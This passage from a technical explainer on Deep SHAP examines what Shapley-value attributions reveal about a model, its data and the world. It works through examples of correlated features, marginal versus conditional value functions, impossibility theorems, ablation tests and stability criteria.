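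Noise is another possible explanation. The researchers warn that small background sets can give unstable estimates, and the 40 baselines used here are well below the 100 described as good in SHAP's documentation. Taking absolute values at each time point also prevents errors from cancelling within a segment. Noise of similar size at every electrode would raise the weak electrodes' scores proportionally more and make the scores more even. Deep SHAP's scores were the most even of the five methods, with a Gini coefficient of 0.185 against 0.216 to 0.234 for the others. Šarčević and Frid describe this low value as a sign of concentration, but a Gini coefficient of 0 means that all the scores are equal. The evenness of the scores fits the noise explanation but does not prove it, and repeating the analysis with 400 baselines would test it directly.

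The study has no known correct ranking, so the other methods may be wrong even where they agree. The researchers present their results as exploratory, not as evidence of biomarkers for depression.

### Using the score for screening

The mean absolute attribution is still useful for choosing which features to investigate, which is why Kim and colleagues keep it as a screening step. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend their form of Deep SHAP for debugging models and finding leads for further study. If a hospital admission number ranks near the top in a mortality model, the developers have probably found a data leak, and neither the exact score nor its sign matters much.

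The score also works for comparisons in which everything else stays the same. For example, with the same network, output and background set, a feature that scores 2 logits for patients at one clinic and 0.2 at another moves the predictions much more at the first clinic. Plotting the individual attributions for that feature would then show whether the difference comes from a few extreme patients or from a shift in all of them.

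## What an attribution says about the model, the data and the world

An analyst who sees a large attribution may conclude that the model uses the feature, that the feature carries information about the outcome, or that changing the feature would change the outcome. Even exact Shapley values, free of Deep SHAP's numerical error, support only some of these claims, and which ones they support depends on the value function.

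### Two thermometers on one pump

Suppose two thermometers measure the same pump and agree 95% of the time. Each reads 1 for hot and 0 otherwise, and each value occurs half the time. A model predicts failure from the first thermometer alone, so f(x) = x1. Both thermometers now read 1, so the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average output.

| Features known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
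|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0) | (0.275, 0.225) |

The marginal function gives x2 no credit, because fixing the second reading does not affect the output. Deep SHAP gives the same result because this model is linear. The conditional function gives x2 almost half the credit, because a second reading of 1 makes a first reading of 1 very likely. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the extreme case in which two such features always have the same value. The conditional values are then 0.25 each, although the model ignores x2.

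Marginal values are therefore the better guide to whether the model uses a feature. If an exact marginal Shapley value is not zero, the output must depend on the feature. The output can also depend on a feature whose value is zero, because contributions can cancel, as they did for the four data points in the previous section.

Deep SHAP offers a weaker guarantee. A feature with no connection to the output receives zero, but a feature whose effects cancel inside the network may not. Consider a network that computes

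f(x) = max(x1, x2) + min(x1, x2) − x2

A network that computes max(x1, x2) + min(x1, x2) − x2 always outputs x1. For the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Deep SHAP gives attributions of (1.5, 0.5) for the maximum and, if the network computes the minimum with a single ReLU, (0, 1) for the minimum. Adding these and subtracting the direct contribution of x2, which is (0, 1), leaves (1.5, 0.5), whereas the exact Shapley values are (2, 0). Deep SHAP therefore attributes 0.5 to x2, even though x2 cannot affect the output.

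Conditional values can show whether a feature carries information about the outcome, but only if the model is good, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out. If f(x) is the true average outcome for inputs like x, then averaging f over the rows that match x on S gives the true average outcome for those rows. But suppose a coding error reverses the first thermometer, so that f(x) = 1 − x1. The conditional value of x2 becomes −0.225, although a hot reading still means failure is more likely.

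Neither function shows whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Replacing the first thermometer with one that always reads 0 would lower the model's output without cooling the pump. The mortality model from the previous section predicted lower risk for heavier people, but that doesn't mean gaining weight would protect anyone. Serious illness often causes weight loss, which could produce the same pattern.

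Causal Shapley values address this by modelling how the features affect each other. They require a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Chen, Lundberg and Lee note that this graph is usually unknown or takes considerable expertise to draw. Causal Shapley values also require estimating many probabilities of what would happen under interventions.

### The dispute over correlated features

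Janzing and colleagues nevertheless defend marginal values with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number someone enters into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes the real features. One can therefore measure the effect of some inputs by setting them to chosen values and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution. The average output under this intervention is the marginal value function.

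Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right one to use, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages are making it worse. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, had justified the marginal function as an approximation to the conditional one.

To support this, they compared the two functions on linear models, taking the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution. One experiment used smartphone movement data with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random observation. The marginal values were much closer to this standard.

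The experiment's standard is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the result was certain apart from estimation error. The experiment shows that correlation can move conditional values far from this standard, but someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the output would not accept the standard.

Janzing and colleagues also answer an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose f(x) = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. x1 is 2 in 90% of cases, and x2 is 2 in 50% of cases. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 0.1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, although the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues consider this sensible because x2 is further from its average and so accounts for more of the output's difference from its average.

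Chen, Lundberg and Lee prefer marginal values because a developer who finds a high conditional value cannot tell whether the model relies on the feature or on something correlated with it, and so may look for a fault in the wrong place. A marginal value points to the inputs that the model's formula contains.

The conditional function also takes more work to estimate than the marginal function. Researchers agree on how to estimate the marginal function, but Chen, Lundberg and Lee list seven kinds of estimator for the conditional one. Some assume a particular distribution for the data, some train a generative model to fill in missing features, and others train a separate model for each set of features. Two analysts can therefore explain the same network with the same data and get different conditional values. Any error in the model used for estimation also becomes an error in the explanation.

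The conditional function also fits Deep SHAP's algorithm poorly, because it averages over different rows for each coalition, whereas Deep SHAP uses the same baselines for every coalition.

### Behaviour that the data do not determine

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. In the example with two thermometers, one reads hot and the other normal in 5% of real cases, but in half of the cases created by combining their readings independently.

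If the thermometers always agree, the four networks below give identical outputs on all real data. The table shows their attributions for the input (1, 1), using (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the background set.

| Network | Exact marginal | Deep SHAP | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3x1 − 2x2 | (1.5, −1) | (1.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
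| x1 + 4·ReLU(x1 − x2) | (1.5, −1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The conditional values depend only on outputs for real data, so they are the same for every network and cannot show that the third network would output 3 if the second thermometer failed and read 0. The marginal values can reveal such differences, but they may reflect behaviour that never matters in practice.

The last row shows that the objection applies differently to Deep SHAP, which runs the network only on the input and the baselines, not on mixtures of them. Deep SHAP passes no attribution through the final ReLU because x1 − x2 is zero for both real rows and software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. The exact marginal calculation also runs the network on the mixture (1, 0), where the output is 5.

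Deep SHAP avoids mixed inputs, but its attributions still depend on more than the network's realistic behaviour. It divides credit according to the network's weights, which can differ without changing any real prediction, as in the first three networks. Developers can also exploit unrealistic inputs to make perturbation-based explanations of their models misleading.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest changing the training if credit should be spread over correlated features. For example, a penalty on the squared weights would favour (x1 + x2)/2 among the linear networks in the table, because its squared weights sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for x1 and 13 for 3x1 − 2x2. The marginal values would then be equal because the model would actually use both features. Only someone who can retrain the model has this option.

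Without such a penalty, two training runs may rely on different thermometers and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows more generally that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when a new training run relies on the other thermometer, so it can't be stable. Ranking the two thermometers as tied would avoid this conflict but leave the order incomplete.

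The proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a particular set of trained networks meets them. For Deep SHAP, the practical test is to train the network several times and compare the rankings. If two correlated features keep swapping ranks, reporting them as a group is more informative than reporting either order.

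### Redundant columns and irrelevant features

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and Scheidegger argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to measuring feature importance. One of their concerns is that adding a column with no new information can change how important the other features appear, when it should not.

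Conditional Shapley values can fail this requirement. Let f(x) = x1 × x2, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0. Knowing either feature alone leaves the average at 0, so each feature receives an attribution of 0.5. Now add a third column that is an exact copy of x1 but is not used by the model.

| Value function | x1 | x2 | Copy of x1 |
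|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Conditional, with the copy | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Marginal, with the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding the copy shifts some of x1's credit to it and also raises x2's credit, even though the model and its predictions have not changed. In the conditional game, x2 now completes the product whenever x1 or its copy comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the possible orders.

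Marginal values avoid this problem for a fixed model, and so does Deep SHAP if the copy has no connection to the output. But a network retrained with the extra column may divide its weights between x1 and the copy, and the attributions would then change because the model has changed.

The same example shows a limitation of both exact values and Deep SHAP. x1 receives an attribution of 0.5, but changing x1 from 1 to −1 would lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The attribution is a share of the difference between the output and its average, and does not predict the effect of changing one feature. Anyone who needs that effect can change the feature and run the network again.

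Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For example, a model with two binary features might output 0 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee an output of 1, but x2 = 1 is not. The only minimal set is therefore {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant by this definition.

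If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average falls to 0.5 given only x2 = 1 and rises to 1 given only x1 = 1. The exact Shapley values are 0.375 for x1 and −0.125 for x2, so the irrelevant feature has a negative attribution.

This is a problem for anyone who treats a nonzero attribution as evidence that the prediction needed the feature. It is less serious for someone who wants to know what moves the average output, because x2 = 1 does make an output of 1 less likely when x1 is unknown. Shapley values also take into account the cases in which x1 is missing, whereas relevance is defined only by what guarantees the final answer.

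The objection concerns exact values, which Deep SHAP may not reproduce. If a network computes this model as 1 − ReLU(x2 − x1), with the four inputs as the background set, Deep SHAP gives 0.25 to x1 and zero to x2. This agrees with the definition of relevance only by accident, because Deep SHAP has no way to find sets of features that guarantee a prediction. The zero arises because the changes in x1 and x2 from the baseline (0, 0) cancel before the ReLU, so the backward pass does not capture the negative effect of x2.

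### What happens near the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows why an attribution cannot generally answer questions such as whether a slightly higher income would improve the score a model gives a loan applicant. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness, which we call additivity, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Exact SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties.

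Two small networks with one input are enough to see the difficulty:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Since x is the only feature, additivity forces its attribution to be 1 in both networks. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the output of A to 1.1 and lowers the output of B to 0.9. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether increasing x from 1 will raise or lower the output.

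The theorem extends this idea to classes of models flexible enough to contain such alternatives. Without strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data, someone using the attributions is not guaranteed to predict the model's response to a change better than by guessing at random. The same limit applies to recourse (finding a change that would reverse a decision) and to identifying spurious features. The paper also shows that inferences from attributions are wrong with significant probability even for very simple models, to which the main theorem does not apply.

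Deep SHAP is additive when the software has the right rules, but it does not always satisfy linearity. The network that computed max(x1, x2) + min(x1, x2) − x2 always output x1, yet Deep SHAP gave credit to x2. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover every network that Deep SHAP might explain. The example with A and B still applies to Deep SHAP, because it uses only additivity.

The theorem does not rule out useful attributions when more is known about the network. If the network is almost linear between the baseline and the input, the multiplier is a good estimate of its slope at the input. A user can check this by running the network at a few points between the two. To find the effect of one specific change, it is simpler to make the change and read the new output, which takes one forward pass.

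### Sensitivity to later layers

An explanation of a network should depend on the whole network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee report that Sixt and colleagues (2020) found many modified backpropagation methods to be independent of the parameters of later layers, with DeepLIFT as the exception.

A method can become insensitive to later layers if it keeps only positive contributions on the way back. Suppose its rule at each of five layers amounts to multiplying by this matrix:

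| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the later layers assign all the credit to the first unit, the credit starts as (1, 0) and ends as (122, 121). If they assign it all to the second unit, it ends as (121, 122). The two explanations would look almost identical on a heat map, even though the later layers credited different units. DeepLIFT keeps negative weights and negative multipliers, so its backward pass can preserve such differences.

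The multipliers at a projection layer summarise all the layers that follow. A method that ignored those layers could not show which units the classifier relies on. However, attributions that depend on every layer can still be inaccurate. For example, Deep SHAP's result for the minimum of two numbers is incorrect even though it depends on the weights after the ReLU.

### Ablation tests

Besides the test on older men, Chen, Lundberg and Lee ran ablation tests on several other models. They replaced features in order of attribution, starting either with the most positive, which should make the output fall quickly, or with the most negative, which should make it rise quickly.

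They compared their method with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling feature orderings. The main tests used chains of models.

| Model explained | Result of the ablation test | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a tree model predicting mortality | Best for negative attributions, close to the best for positive ones | About 100 times faster than the other three |
| Image network followed by a tree model, recognising zeros | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME | About 10 times faster than the alternatives |
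| Fraud and credit models feeding a bank's risk model | Close to the best methods | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME |

For the images, the researchers replaced the top 10% of positive or negative pixels and repeated the test 20 times, with five random images each time. For the bank data, they replaced the top five of 22 features. They explained predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines.

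None of these tests used a single ordinary neural network, so they are better evidence about the extension to mixed models than about Deep SHAP itself. For ordinary networks, Chen, Lundberg and Lee cite another group's ablation tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, in which Deep SHAP with multiple baselines was fast and performed well. They also found that attributions for randomly generated networks did well in their own ablation tests. This fits the view that marginal attributions describe what a model does, whether or not its predictions are good.

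An ablation test doesn't measure the sizes of the attributions, and it can also miss an error in their order. For the network that computes the smaller of two numbers, Deep SHAP gave (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5). If x2 is replaced first, the output drops from 1 to 0 in one step. This is the best possible result, so Deep SHAP gets a perfect score even though x1 should get half the credit.

Replacing features one at a time also creates unrealistic combinations, so the test shares the main weakness of marginal values. If the model behaves strangely on such inputs, an attribution method can score well by describing that behaviour. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recognise that no single evaluation is sufficient and combine ablation with comparisons to medical and financial knowledge. But a plausible finding may reflect what is true of the world without showing how the model reached its prediction.

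### Stability under redundancy

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four conditions that a reliable explanation should meet:

- It changes little when small amounts of noise affect the input.
- It treats redundant features consistently.
- It changes gradually as the model's parameters change.
- It changes little when the distribution of the data shifts slightly.

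They argue that DeepLIFT meets the conditions on noise, model changes and data shifts as long as no unit crosses an activation threshold. It fails their redundancy condition, which requires redundant features to receive equal credit. Their counterexample is a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose features are always equal but whose weights differ. With weights of 3 and 1, an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives attributions of 3 and 1.

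Rescale is exact for this model, so the marginal Shapley values are also 3 and 1, and DeepLIFT's approximation does not cause the failure. Equal credit would hide that the model responds three times as strongly to a change in x1 as to an equal change in x2. The unequal attributions are useful to a developer worried that one of two sensors might fail. The condition makes more sense for someone who regards both columns as measurements of one thing, and that person can add the attributions. Their sum is 4 whenever the model's weights add up to 4.

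The paper is also unclear about what consistent treatment of redundant features requires. In its proof about DeepLIFT, redundant features should receive equal credit. In an experiment that duplicated one axis of a motion sensor, DeepLIFT gave the original 0.38 and the copy 0.36, and Deep SHAP gave 0.33 and 0.31. These shares are nearly equal, but the paper criticises DeepLIFT for splitting the credit and prefers its own method, MCIR, because MCIR merges the two columns.

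Sengupta and colleagues conclude that Deep SHAP meets the noise condition if its estimates are continuous, but fails the redundancy condition in general. They also conclude that its behaviour under model changes and data shifts depends on the background set.

The paper also reports how far explanations changed on three datasets, using 100 background samples for Deep SHAP and a baseline of zeros for DeepLIFT. A lower number means a more stable explanation.

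| Drift caused by redundancy | Deep SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Smartphone movement data | 0.765 | 0.997 |
| Norwegian electricity demand | 0.977 | 0.999 |

Deep SHAP was more stable on all three, but several problems make the numbers hard to trust. The paper defines drift as an average distance, which cannot be negative, yet it reports −0.289 for SHAP under model changes on the movement data. The electricity model is a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals, and the standard DeepLIFT rules are inadequate for such multiplication. MCIR has zero drift everywhere, but according to the paper, this is true by construction.

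A method can also be stable without explaining anything. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method which always returns the same attributions gets a perfect score. In their measurements, random attributions changed less over time than Deep SHAP's on all three datasets. On the brain recordings, the change was 0.004 for random attributions and 0.012 for Deep SHAP.
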